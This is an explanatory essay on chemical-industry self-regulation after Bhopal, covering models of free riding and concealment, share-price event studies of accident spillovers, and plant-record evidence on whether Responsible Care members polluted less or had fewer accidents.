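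Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Lenox considers going further and letting leading firms punish those that fail to comply. Chemical companies buy a lot from one another, so participants could charge non-participants more for ingredients. The danger is that permission to do this would also shelter price-fixing. The government could also impose the industry's standard on every firm, which would end free-riding but would no longer be self-regulation.

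### How a programme can survive its free riders

A voluntary programme can work without every firm taking part. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that will face a tax on its emissions unless it meets a target voluntarily. In their simplest case, two identical firms each emit 10 units, and the regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16. If both firms cut to 8, each earns 96. If only one acts, it has to cut to 6 and earns 84, while the other still emits 10 and earns 100. If neither acts, both pay the tax and each earns 64.

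A firm that expects the other to do nothing will meet the target alone, since 84 is better than 64. But if both are cutting, either can gain by stopping, so in the stable outcome one firm makes all the cuts and the other free-rides. With more firms, the only stable programme that meets the target is run by the smallest group whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. They all stay because the programme would collapse if one left. A member of any larger group could leave without causing a collapse.

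The threat of regulation can lead the 20 firms to the same result. Suppose the government threatens a rule that would cost every firm 4 a year unless at least 12 of them take the precaution. When 11 have taken it, the twelfth loses 1 by doing so (it pays 3 and gets back 2) but avoids the rule's cost of 4, so it joins. A thirteenth would also lose 1, but the rule has already been avoided, so it stays out. Twelve firms then protect the industry and eight free-ride. Here the government sets the number of participants, whereas in Dawson and Segerson's model that number follows from how much each participant has to cut.

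The programme may never begin, because no firm gains by going first. Dawson and Segerson find that zero participation can also be stable in their model, although they expect firms to settle on the outcome that leaves them better off. If the programme does begin, checking that the 12 keep their word costs money. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that economists had neglected this obvious need. If enforcement costs each participant 1, taking part costs 2 instead of 1. That is still worth paying to avoid a rule that costs 4, but not to avoid one that costs 1.5.

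Most importantly, the arrangement depends on a threshold. Each of the 12 knows that if it drops out, the rule will follow. A reputation usually has no such threshold. One more careless firm makes things slightly worse for everyone, and no firm can believe that the industry's good name depends on its own precautions. A definite threat of regulation should therefore hold a group together better than a general fear of public distrust.

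Lenox sorts firms into four positions by asking whether they join the industry's programme and whether they actually do what it calls for.

| Position | Joins? | Does the work? | What would put a firm there in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Yes | Yes | It owns at least seven plants, or the programme would collapse without it |
| Laggard | Yes | No | Membership brings benefits, and the association rarely catches or expels anyone |
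| Loner | No | Yes | An accident would cost it more than 30, so the precaution pays for itself |
| Free rider | No | No | It has an ordinary share of the losses and nothing to gain from membership |

He describes the leaders in Responsible Care as large companies that specialised in chemicals, such as Dow and Du Pont. The free riders were mostly small or made few chemicals, and their absence probably didn't bother outsiders much. Loners may be highly visible or foreign companies that face more pressure than most, and they may stay out of the programme to avoid being associated with its worst members.

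Laggards do more damage than free riders, because they make membership a less reliable sign of good performance. If a programme makes its members look alike, poor performers have the most to gain by joining, a tendency called *adverse selection*. Members may also take less care because membership protects them from blame, which is called *moral hazard*. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care. His remedy is to inspect members and expel those that don't comply, which also discourages such firms from joining. The association has no equivalent remedy for free riders, since it can't expel a company that never joined.

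### Paying to be told apart

A firm that has taken the precaution still loses 7.6 a year to accidents at its 19 careless rivals (19 × 0.20 × 2). It would save all of this if outsiders could tell it apart and stopped blaming it for the others, so it would pay up to 7.6 a year for convincing proof that it is different. Policing all 19 rivals would cost 19 and remove only half of the spillover. Splintering is therefore much better than policing for an ordinary firm, if outsiders are willing to treat firms separately.

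Splintering makes firms safer if the proof depends on real safety. A firm that could get such proof only by taking the precaution would gain 2 + 7.6 = 9.6, much more than the original 2, so the precaution would be worth taking as long as the proof itself cost less than 6.6. But escaping blame for rivals' accidents is also worth 7.6 to a careless firm. If a new name or logo is enough, careless firms will buy one too, and outsiders will soon learn to ignore them.

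Careful firms can also break away from the rest of the industry together. Lenox suggests that leading firms might set participants in a programme apart from non-participants, so that only participants enjoy the better reputation. Suppose ten careful firms do this and the other ten stay careless. Each member then loses 1.8 a year to accidents at the other nine members, while an expelled firm would lose 4 to accidents at its ten new companions. Expulsion now adds 2.2 to a firm's yearly losses, so a 45% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a member from skipping the precaution. If outsiders trust the programme's label, the association can penalise a member by withdrawing it, and antitrust law allows this as long as the association does nothing more.

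When a firm escapes the shared penalty, the firms left behind may lose its policing as well as its good example, because it no longer gains anything from their safety. If it was the firm facing a spillover of 12, no other firm will take over the policing. However, Neeman and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Zhang in which good producers leave a shared country-of-origin label because others free-ride on it. Their departure reduces the free-riding and can improve the group's reputation, presumably because the remaining producers have fewer good ones to hide behind.

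Successful policing also makes breaking away less attractive. If all 19 rivals took the precaution, a firm would lose only 3.8 a year because of them, and being told apart from them would be worth only half as much to the firm.

### When hiding an accident is cheaper than preventing it

So far, the example has assumed that outsiders learn of every accident. Suppose instead that a firm can hide one at a cost of 2. Of the 20 the firm loses in an accident, 10 is physical damage, which secrecy can't undo, and 10 comes from outsiders' reactions, such as fines and lost customers. If the secret holds, the firm spends 2 to save 10, and each of the other firms saves 2 without paying anything.

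Because of the collective penalty, rivals gain twice as much from a neighbour's concealment as from its precaution. The precaution is worth 0.2 a year to each rival, while successfully hiding all the neighbour's accidents is worth 0.20 × 2 = 0.4. Concealment also weakens the owner's motive for prevention. A hidden accident costs the owner 12 instead of 20, so the precaution returns only 1.2, and a neighbour who wanted to subsidise it would have to offer 1.8 instead of 1.

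The risk of discovery works against this. Suppose that outsiders react three times as strongly when they uncover a hidden accident, so that the owner loses 30 instead of 10 and each other firm loses 6 instead of 2. After an accident, the owner will hide it only if

2 + 30 × (chance of discovery) < 10,

which means a chance of discovery below about 27%. Above that, it reports the accident. But it still doesn't take the precaution, because a reported accident costs it 20, as before, and the precaution returns 2 for an outlay of 3. Exposure stops the hiding and brings back the ordinary free-rider problem.

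A well-organised industry behaves differently. Imagine that the 20 firms have solved all their free-rider problems and choose whatever costs them least as a group. These are their average yearly losses per plant, including the cost of the precaution:

| Chance that a hidden accident comes out | Hide, don't prevent | Prevent, and hide what still happens | Prevent and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **2.4** | 4.2 | 8.8 |
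| 10% | **5.3** | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 8.2 | **7.1** | 8.8 |
| 40% | 13.9 | 10.0 | **8.8** |

When the chance of discovery is below 12.5%, the united industry hides its accidents and doesn't try to prevent them. Between 12.5% and about 32%, it takes the precaution but hides the accidents that still happen. Above that, it takes the precaution and reports accidents. The cohesion that lets members police each other also lets them keep each other's secrets, and which they do depends on what outsiders can find out. The table includes only the companies' losses. People who live near the plants are worse off when firms hide accidents, since they may not know what has harmed them or whom to sue.

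Companies can hide small leaks, near misses and slow pollution, though not a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. These smaller events may also be the best warnings of a larger disaster, so a shared penalty could suppress the reports that would help other plants avoid one.

Research on self-regulation mostly deals with milder forms of concealment. King and Lenox describe how an industry standard can act as a "smoke screen". It makes firms look alike, so outsiders can't learn from the different ways firms would otherwise have responded to public pressure. After an accident, each firm can also point to its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent. The smoke screen works only while outsiders find it hard to judge members' actual performance. Peer pressure can also work against the common good. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) used computer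 simulations to show that some incentives lead group members to discourage one another from contributing.

In the experiments Ostrom reviews, outside rules sometimes displaced people's own willingness to cooperate. She thinks the worst case may be an authority that imposes rules but checks compliance only weakly, because members then don't develop their own norms and run little risk when they deceive. In the table, an inspector who finds one hidden accident in ten costs the industry money but doesn't change its behaviour.

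### Conditions for each response

An industry can show several of these responses at once, since its members differ in size, exposure and safety. The theory predicts each under the following conditions:

- Members police one another when one of them, or a few that can trust each other to share the cost, have enough at stake to pay for it. They also need to see what others do and to have a penalty that costs an offender more than it saves by cheating. Policing leads to prevention only if hidden accidents are likely to come out.
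- Members free-ride when there are many of them, each bears a small part of the loss, and policing is expensive or leaving is painless. A smaller group may still keep a programme going if a definite outside threat makes each participant's contribution decisive.
- Members splinter when outsiders are able and willing to treat them separately, the others are careless, and proof of being different costs less than the spillover it removes. This makes firms safer only if careless ones can't get the same proof.
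- Members conceal failures when these are small enough to hide, most of the loss comes from outsiders' reactions, and discovery is unlikely or brings little extra punishment. Strong loyalty within the group makes concealment easier.

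## Share prices: whether accidents hurt rival firms

The theory of self-policing starts from the claim that one company's accident costs its competitors money. Executives said so after Bhopal, but their recollections and the opinion polls don't show how large the loss was. Share prices can show this, because investors who expect an accident to bring other companies stricter rules, more expensive insurance or fewer customers will pay less for those companies' shares, usually within days.

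### How an event study works

An *event study* compares what a share did after a piece of news with what it would probably have done anyway. The researcher takes about a year of daily returns from before the event and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

expected return = a + b × market return.

Here a is the share's average daily drift, and b (its "beta") measures how strongly it follows the market. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a is zero, b is 0.9, and the market rises 1% on the day after an accident while the share falls 0.3%. The expected return is 0.9%, so the abnormal return is −1.2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns.

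The method suits accidents because they are unexpected and managers can't time them to coincide with other announcements. Choosing how many days to count involves a compromise, because a short window misses facts that emerge slowly, as the death toll at Bhopal did, and a long one includes unrelated news.

An abnormal return shows that investors have changed their minds about a firm's future profits, but it doesn't show why. They may fear new regulation, a boycott, or a similar accident at the firm itself. The return is also a net figure. *Spillover Effects from the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* (Barth, Eckert and colleagues, 2021) separates a *contagion effect*, the harm that suspicion or closer scrutiny does to rivals, from a *competitive effect*, the gain to rivals that win the troubled firm's customers or staff. A rival that loses 1% to suspicion and gains 1% from new business has no abnormal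 return.

### The month after Bhopal

In *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995) sorted US chemical companies by whether they used cyanates or isocyanates, the family of chemicals that leaked at Bhopal. Union Carbide's shares had an abnormal return of −4.3% on 3 December 1984, the first trading day after the leak, and −13.1% three days later. The cumulative loss was about 34% by the middle of the month and still about 26% in early January.

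The other companies lost far less. Over the first five trading days, companies that used the related chemicals lost 1.9% and the rest lost 1.2%. Both results are statistically weak, since chance alone would produce losses this large almost one time in ten. Both groups recovered their losses within about a month. Kalra and colleagues think investors first marked the shares down for uncertainty as well as for the bad news, then reversed part of the markdown as the facts became clearer.

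Investors therefore told companies apart much better than the public did. Unlike the more distant neighbours in Dow Canada's survey, they concentrated most of the loss in Union Carbide's shares, and they marked down the companies with the most similar chemistry slightly more than other rivals.

Investors may also have distinguished between companies by how much they disclosed about the environment. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that other chemical firms' shares fell after Bhopal, but fell less for firms that had written more about the environment in earlier financial reports. They think investors took fuller reporting as a sign that a firm was managing its exposure to future regulation. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* found some evidence of the same pattern when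 Congress amended the Superfund law in 1986. Shares fell more for firms with greater exposure to cleanup costs, but fuller disclosure was associated with a smaller fall.

If that is right, openness helped firms with investors, even though Lenox expects it to achieve little with activists. But Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, call the disclosure evidence from Bhopal weak and point to a rival theory that poor performers write more about the environment to look concerned.

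### Ninety-two smaller accidents

Barnett and King asked whether Bhopal, a single event of exceptional scale, changed how investors reacted to ordinary accidents. They searched newspaper archives for terms such as "gas leak" and "explosion" and found 359 candidates, including irrelevant ones such as chlorine burns in swimming pools. They could establish the date, place, severity and responsible firm for 123. From these they dropped Bhopal itself, 15 accidents that hurt nobody, and 15 that coincided with other news about the company. The remaining 92 accidents took place between 1980 and 2000.

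For each accident, the study measured the five-day abnormal returns of the other firms in a sample of 735 with chemical operations, giving 30,751 pairs of firm and accident. It also recorded whether each firm owned a plant in the same narrow line of business as the accident. The companies responsible lost about 1% on average, and more if a worker died. Over the whole period, other firms with a plant in the same line lost about 0.15% after an accident with the average number of employee injuries (around 3.5), and a further 0.83% if the accident killed someone.

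Those averages cover years with very different results. The table gives the expected return after an accident with average injuries. Barnett and King report the figures for firms in the same line of business, and the figures for other chemical firms can be calculated from the coefficients they publish.

| Period | Firms with a plant in the same line | Other chemical firms | Share of observations |
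|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | −0.3% | +0.6% | 4% |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | −1.1% | −0.2% | 17% |
| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | About 0 | +0.8% | 79% |

For a company worth $5 billion, a 1.1% loss is $55 million, and the accident behind it may have injured three or four people at another company's plant. Barnett and King quote a Monsanto manager who complained after Bhopal that even minor spills had become front-page news. They think companies founded Responsible Care mostly because they feared another large accident, and they use the small ones to test whether the programme worked.

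The table supports their account, but less firmly than the number of observations suggests. If the number of listed firms stayed roughly steady, the 4% of observations from before Bhopal cover only about four accidents, which is a small baseline. The returns of hundreds of firms after the same accident are also not independent tests, because chemical shares tend to rise and fall together.

Another doubt is that some of the improvement after 1989 may have come from the whole chemical sector doing better than its past relationship with the market predicted. Barnett and King's calculation assumes the same gap, about 0.9 percentage points, in every period between firms in the same line of business and the rest, so any change over time applies to all of them equally. The sample includes any firm with chemical operations, and it is hard to see why an explosion at a paint factory in the 1990s should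 have raised a drug company's shares by 0.8%.

### Accidents at member companies

Barnett and King's comparison of members and non-members is less open to this objection, because there they could control for each year separately. With those controls, before Responsible Care existed, other firms' share prices fell about 1.2 percentage points more after an accident at a member of the trade association than after one at a non-member, whereas under the programme they fell about 0.3 points less. Once they allowed for who had caused the accident, Barnett and King found no significant improvement after accidents at non-members.

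When another firm had an accident, members' shares did no better than non-members' shares, whether or not that firm belonged to the programme. Barnett and King, borrowing from a Robert Frost poem about mending a stone wall, write that companies "wall in" the effects of their own accidents but don't wall out the effects of others'. A company that joined protected its competitors, including those that hadn't joined, and depended on them to protect it.

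This comparison also includes few accidents from before the programme. Barnett and King's published averages imply that about 20 of the 92 accidents happened before 1990 and that non-members caused perhaps four of those. If investors happened to find those four easy to dismiss, members' accidents before the programme would look unusually harmful by comparison, and the later improvement would look larger than it was.

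### Reassurance or better conduct

Barnett and King think this happened because members got better at informing and reassuring outsiders. They doubt that improved safety was the reason, since earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Under the first code, on community relations, companies gave thousands of plant tours, while the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said that he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still didn't expect the industry to be safe all the time.

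This kind of reassurance could work both before and after an accident. Someone who already knows roughly how often small accidents happen learns little from the next one, so they have less reason to think worse of other plants. People also react more calmly when they understand the system that failed. A train crash may kill many passengers without making anyone doubt railways, while a small leak at a nuclear waste site can look like a warning of something much worse. After an accident, the association could quickly put emergency crews in touch with company experts, and larger members helped smaller ones respond.

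Barnett and King didn't measure any of this communication, but inferred its effect from share prices. For a plant tour to affect share prices, it would have to calm the neighbours, they would have to make fewer demands on regulators, and investors would have to notice. Investors may equally have believed that members had become safer, whether or not they had. Joint lobbying is a less likely cause, because it should have softened the effect of non-members' accidents too.

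People may also have forgotten about Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the disaster to their calculations, and it had no significant effect. The test is limited because time since Bhopal and time under Responsible Care increased together, and one version of the measure overlapped heavily with the period before the leak. But forgetting should have reduced the harm from every firm's accidents, and the reduction was mainly in the harm from accidents at Responsible Care members. General environmental concern doesn't seem to have faded either. Flammer (2012) describes outside pressure on companies to treat the environment well as growing greatly over the decades, and argues that this made bad environmental news more damaging to the firm concerned.

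The new disclosure law is harder to rule out as an explanation. Its first figures on toxic releases were published shortly before the first Responsible Care code, and if they helped outsiders tell plants apart, investors should have learned less about other firms from one firm's accident. Controls for each year would fully remove this effect only if it was the same for all firms. It may have been larger for members, which were bigger than non-members, more specialised in chemicals and concentrated in dirtier lines of business, so investors may have learned more about them from the figures. Barnett and King suggest that voluntary programmes can partly replace disclosure laws, but we can't tell from their data how much of the improvement came from the law.

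The evidence against two other possibilities is more convincing. The results held after accounting for how recent and severe the previous accident had been, in case a run of bad news was affecting the reaction. They also held after a statistical correction for companies choosing whether to join.

Accidents and the other factors in the study explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in abnormal returns. Share prices respond to many kinds of news, and a typical five-day abnormal return in the sample was several percentage points up or down. A small measured average effect can still be real, provided other news doesn't tend to arrive at the same time as the accidents. But it takes many accidents to measure such an effect well, and there were few before 1990.

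### Who gained, and why members stayed

If outsiders gained as much as members, each company had a reason to leave and save the expense. Lenox's 2006 study, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, fits the share-price results well, since it found that members stayed for a general benefit. Dawson and Segerson's model shows that a programme can survive free riders, and Lenox's earlier working paper reports evidence from Responsible Care that a critical number of firms can sustain one. He presumes that these are the firms with the most to lose if it fails.

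The correction for membership choice offers some support for this. Companies whose unobserved traits made them likely to join also tended to lose more when other firms had accidents, so the joiners seem to have had more at stake. Barnett and King also mention reports of large chemical companies pressuring their suppliers to take part, but these anecdotes are few and don't establish what held the programme together.

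*Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007) suggests that members did gain something non-members didn't. It studied volatility, or how widely share prices swing, rather than how prices reacted to particular accidents. Chemical shares became more volatile after Bhopal, and under Responsible Care they became less volatile for members but not for non-members. This doesn't strictly contradict the later finding, because a company's shares can become steadier for reasons unrelated to rivals' accidents, such as a milder reaction to its own accidents. But it does make it harder to say that outsiders got all the benefits of membership without joining.

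All these gains went to shareholders. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, King calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective", but adds that it neither attracted more responsible firms nor made members perform better. He worries that such programmes may win "undue credence" from regulators and the public. If, as Barnett and King believe, reassurance removed most of the harm that one company's accidents did to the rest, it also removed much of the companies' reason to watch each other.

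### When rivals lose and when they gain

Studies of other industries show that the harm to rivals can be large. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall, although its dealers might have hoped to win worried customers. After somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, makers of non-prescription drugs lost $4.06 billion in market value, by one estimate. Electric utilities' shares also fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

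Oil spills have had more varied effects. Other oil companies' shares rose after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, probably because investors expected disrupted supplies to raise the price of oil. After the BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Heflin and Wallace found no industry-wide reaction in share prices, but firms that drilled offshore in US waters lost value. These firms faced tighter safety rules and a six-month halt to new deepwater permits, however safely they had operated. In their next annual reports, 23 of the 27 offshore drillers in the sample mentioned the spill, compared with 19 of the other 130 companies. The energy industry's reputation still dropped sharply after the spill, so an industry can lose public esteem without most of its members losing market value.

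The Volkswagen scandal shows both contagion and competition. In September 2015 the company admitted to fitting diesel cars with software that turned on the full emission controls only during official tests. Barth and colleagues estimate that over the first five trading days, Volkswagen's shares lost €27.4 billion in value, its competitors' shares €18.3 billion and its suppliers' shares €12.6 billion. The losses were concentrated among European carmakers and Volkswagen's own suppliers, and the average fall in share prices among competitors worldwide wasn't statistically significant. European carmakers' shares soon recovered but their bonds did not, so a study of shares alone would have missed part of the damage. Suppliers without ties to Volkswagen gained, according to a 2020 study by Jacobs and Singhal that Barth and colleagues cite.

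Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that the Volkswagen emissions scandal lowered the value US buyers placed on other German cars by an average of $2,057, and cut annual US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by 34.6%. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but too few to make up for the damage. Buyers seem to have treated "German engineering" as a shared reputation. Their suspicion was partly justified, since investigators later linked most large carmakers to some kind of emissions problem. But those carmakers included non-German companies that buyers had spared.

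In these cases, the damage from a failure spread furthest among firms that seemed to share its cause, whether a chemical, a drilling method or a national style of engineering, and among firms that the same new rule would cover. Rivals gained when a failure cut supply and raised prices, or when business could move to firms with no link to the one that failed. The General Motors result shows that easy switching does not guarantee such gains. Car buyers could easily choose another brand, but investors apparently took a recall at one American manufacturer as bad news about the others.

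A penalty that spreads to rival firms can also change how they behave. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, found that after a high-profile environmental lawsuit, the defendant's industry peers released fewer chemicals than comparable firms in other industries and disclosed more about their pollution. The peers also attracted more negative reports about their environmental records, so each had a reason to clean up its plants whether or not its competitors did. Their profits suffered, especially at the firms that cut releases most, probably because the cuts were expensive.

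## Plant records: whether members polluted less and had fewer accidents

Barnett and King found that investors came to treat an accident at a Responsible Care member as a smaller threat to other chemical companies, but investors may have been responding to reassurance rather than to safer plants. Economists have checked more directly by comparing members' plants with other chemical plants in two sets of government records, the Toxics Release Inventory and the reports that employers must file on any accident that kills a worker or puts at least three in hospital. They have found no good evidence that membership reduced pollution, and some evidence that it increased it. The results on accidents are more favourable to the programme but much less reliable.

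### Comparing unlike plants

Even a well-run plant that makes cellulose fibres releases far more toxic chemicals than one that makes industrial gases, so King and Lenox scored each plant against others in the same narrow line of business. They took the 246 chemicals that stayed on the Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to those that require an emergency response after even a small spill. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and line of business, they estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant with a given number of workers. A plant that released more than expected got a worse score, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

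The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

The inventory doesn't record how much a plant produces, so the number of workers has to stand in for output. A company that makes more chemicals with fewer people therefore looks dirtier than it is. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other companies did. King and Lenox acknowledge both problems.

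### Which companies belonged

Members in 1990 were larger than other companies, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known the names were by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. Members also tended to be in dirtier lines of business, and to pollute more than other companies in the same line.

Whether a company was a member depended more on its line of business than on whether it polluted more than expected for that line. The study's coefficients imply that a company with average values on every measure had about a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. That chance rose to about 5% if the company polluted one standard deviation (a measure of spread) more than expected for its line of business, and to about 9% if its lines of business were one standard deviation dirtier.

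This pattern fits adverse selection, but it doesn't show that companies joined to hide poor performance. Most members in 1990 had never applied to join Responsible Care, because they already belonged to the Chemical Manufacturers Association when it made the programme compulsory. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, uses a later data set covering 1988 to 2001. In it, 89% of the records for members' plants came from companies that had been in the association before the programme began. Heavy polluters had good reason to belong long before then, because the association lobbied for the industry.

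Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test, because they knew what membership involved. They too polluted more for their line of business than the companies that stayed out, but the association was only about half as strong as among the 1990 members. The companies that left in those years were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme, and no sign of clean companies leaving to escape the others' bad reputation.

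### Whether members cut pollution faster

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so we need to compare how fast members' emissions fell with how fast other companies' did.

King and Lenox first compared how much companies' scores improved each year from 1990 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for differences in size, visibility and starting pollution. Because members might have differed in other ways that the data didn't capture, King and Lenox also used a *fixed-effects* model, which compares each company with itself at other times to remove the effect of any lasting differences between companies. In that model, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

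This second result is weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on the few companies that joined or left during the period, because data from companies that were members throughout can't show what membership changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point to a flaw in the data King and Lenox used to estimate a plant's size in earlier years. The estimates relied partly on the change in output that plants reported, and plants had no standard way of calculating it. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors tend to hide real differences, whether good or bad.

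King and Lenox's other comparison uses the years before the programme as well. It asks how much the yearly rate of pollution cuts rose after 1990, and its coefficients imply the following increases, in percentage points a year:

| What the model compares | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, each with itself over time | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
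| Plants, each with itself over time | 19.3 | 10.7 |

Members' cuts accelerated less than non-members' in all four versions, by a statistically significant margin each time. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before the programme. That is a fair reading of the company figures, which give a firm with one plant the same weight as Du Pont. The plant figures imply that members' cuts did speed up, but by less than non-members'.

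The acceleration among non-members is harder to interpret. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed activists' attention to companies that hadn't joined. Non-members may also have copied methods that members developed. If either is true, comparing members with non-members understates the good the programme did. But there are only three years of data from before the programme, and these were the first years of public reporting, when many companies were seeing their releases in print for the first time. Smaller companies may have taken longer to react.

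### Correcting for who joins

A simple comparison of members with non-members will understate the programme's effect if companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help. It will overstate the effect if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined to get credit for it.

Economists often deal with this problem by using an *instrumental variable*, something that makes people more likely to join but has no other effect on the result. Suppose we want to know whether gym membership makes people fitter. We can't just compare members with non-members, because people who are keen on exercise are more likely to join. But people who live near a gym are also more likely to join, and living near one doesn't in itself make them fitter. If they are fitter on average, the gym is probably the reason. The method fails if living near a gym is linked to fitness in some other way, such as keen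 exercisers choosing to move there.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all its plants. They give the example of Dow facing pressure from local officials to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less to lose by promising to cut pollution, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana.

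The study used six instruments of this general kind. Three describe the company's other plants: how much of their pollution fell under strict federal technology rules, how dirty their lines of business were, and what the surrounding neighbourhoods were like. The other three are the share of other plants in the same line of business that belonged to the programme, whether the company was a member the year before, and whether it was in the trade association before the programme existed.

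The instruments based on other plants fail if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. A company with a central engineering department might well do so, and the Louisiana plant would then become cleaner for reasons unrelated to membership. Past membership may fail as an instrument because the management traits that led a company to join an association in 1988 may still have affected how much its plants polluted in 1998. Last year's membership was by far the best predictor of this year's, raising an average plant's estimated chance of belonging from under 2% to 91%.

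Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the instruments were consistent with one another and that the estimate hardly changed when they left out last year's membership. This is reassuring, but such checks can't detect a flaw that all the instruments share.

Without the correction, members' plants released about a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker than comparable plants. With it, the difference shrank to about 5%, which could easily be due to chance; the plausible range ran from 2% less pollution to 12% more. Most of the original gap therefore probably arose because companies that found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to be members. This is the best evidence of adverse selection in the plant records, though much of the selection took place before Responsible Care existed.

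The published version of the study estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. For pollution relative to plant size, the increase was 15.1%, about three times the main estimate in the working paper. The sample had grown by about a fifth, to 3,278 plants, but covered the same years. The estimate changed so much between versions that its exact size doesn't deserve much trust. It is safer to conclude that membership didn't cut pollution substantially, since even the most favourable end of the working paper's range was a reduction of 2%.

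A footnote in the working paper gives figures more favourable to the programme. From 1990 to 2000, average pollution per worker fell by 11.8% a year among members and by only 2.6% among non-members. But members started from a much higher level, and a few very dirty plants can dominate an average like this. If those plants cleaned up because of new federal rules, the members' average would fall steeply even if the programme had achieved nothing.

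### Looking for the leaders

The average effect could be near zero even if a few leaders made large cuts in pollution while other members free-rode, as in Dawson and Segerson's model. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such leaders by letting the effect of membership vary from plant to plant.

Membership had much the same effect at large and small plants, and at large and small companies, although in theory big companies with a lot at stake should improve the most. The effect was somewhat better at plants that had been very dirty, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members, and worse at clean plants. Membership significantly reduced pollution in only about 1% of the yearly records for members' plants, and significantly increased it in about 35%.

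The study also estimated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined and behaved as members did. Pollution would have risen significantly at 377 of them and fallen significantly at 17. These estimates depend on the same instruments as the average effect, so they are open to the same doubts. But they make it unlikely that the programme led Dow, Du Pont and the other large founders to cut pollution on behalf of everyone else.

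### Whether membership made companies take less care

Moral hazard could explain a rise in pollution, and there is some evidence that membership reassured regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and that members' planned inspections may have been more lenient. Li and Khanna focused on planned inspections because, unlike inspections after an accident, they aren't triggered by a plant's current performance. Members were no less likely than non-members to be inspected overall.

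So part of the mechanism was in place, but these were safety inspections, and a different agency oversees the releases involved in the rise in estimated pollution. Nobody has shown that the plants with the lightest inspections were the ones that polluted more. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say their study can't identify the cause of the increase. They suggest that companies may also have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

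Telephone surveys provide simpler evidence that some members promised more than they did. Responsible Care required companies to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. The group was hardly neutral, but its test was fair because any neighbour could have made the same call.

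### The accident records

Reducing pollution was only one of the programme's aims, and the disaster that prompted it was an accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, were the first to test whether self-regulation prevents accidents. They matched federal accident reports to 2,963 chemical plants for 1988 to 2001.

Members' plants had more accidents per plant than other plants but, by a rough estimate, about 45% fewer per worker. Slides presenting the study *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, show 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants and 1.12 for every 100 other plants. But members' plants had more workers who could be injured. In the pollution study's similar sample, they averaged 264 workers, compared with 102 at other plants. The per-worker estimate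 combines these two sets of figures and ignores what each plant made.

To correct for the choice to join, the accident study used a single instrumental variable, the share of a company's toxic releases made up of federally listed hazardous air pollutants. Companies must install special equipment to control these pollutants whether or not they join Responsible Care. Because the programme also asks for pollution cuts, joining costs less for a company that already has to make them.

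Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give several reasons why this share shouldn't otherwise affect accidents. Companies control the pollutants by burning or absorbing gases before they leave the plant, but prevent accidents by fitting guards and monitoring pressures. Different agencies enforce the pollution and safety rules. People who develop cancer or other slow illnesses from the pollutants also won't appear in accident reports.

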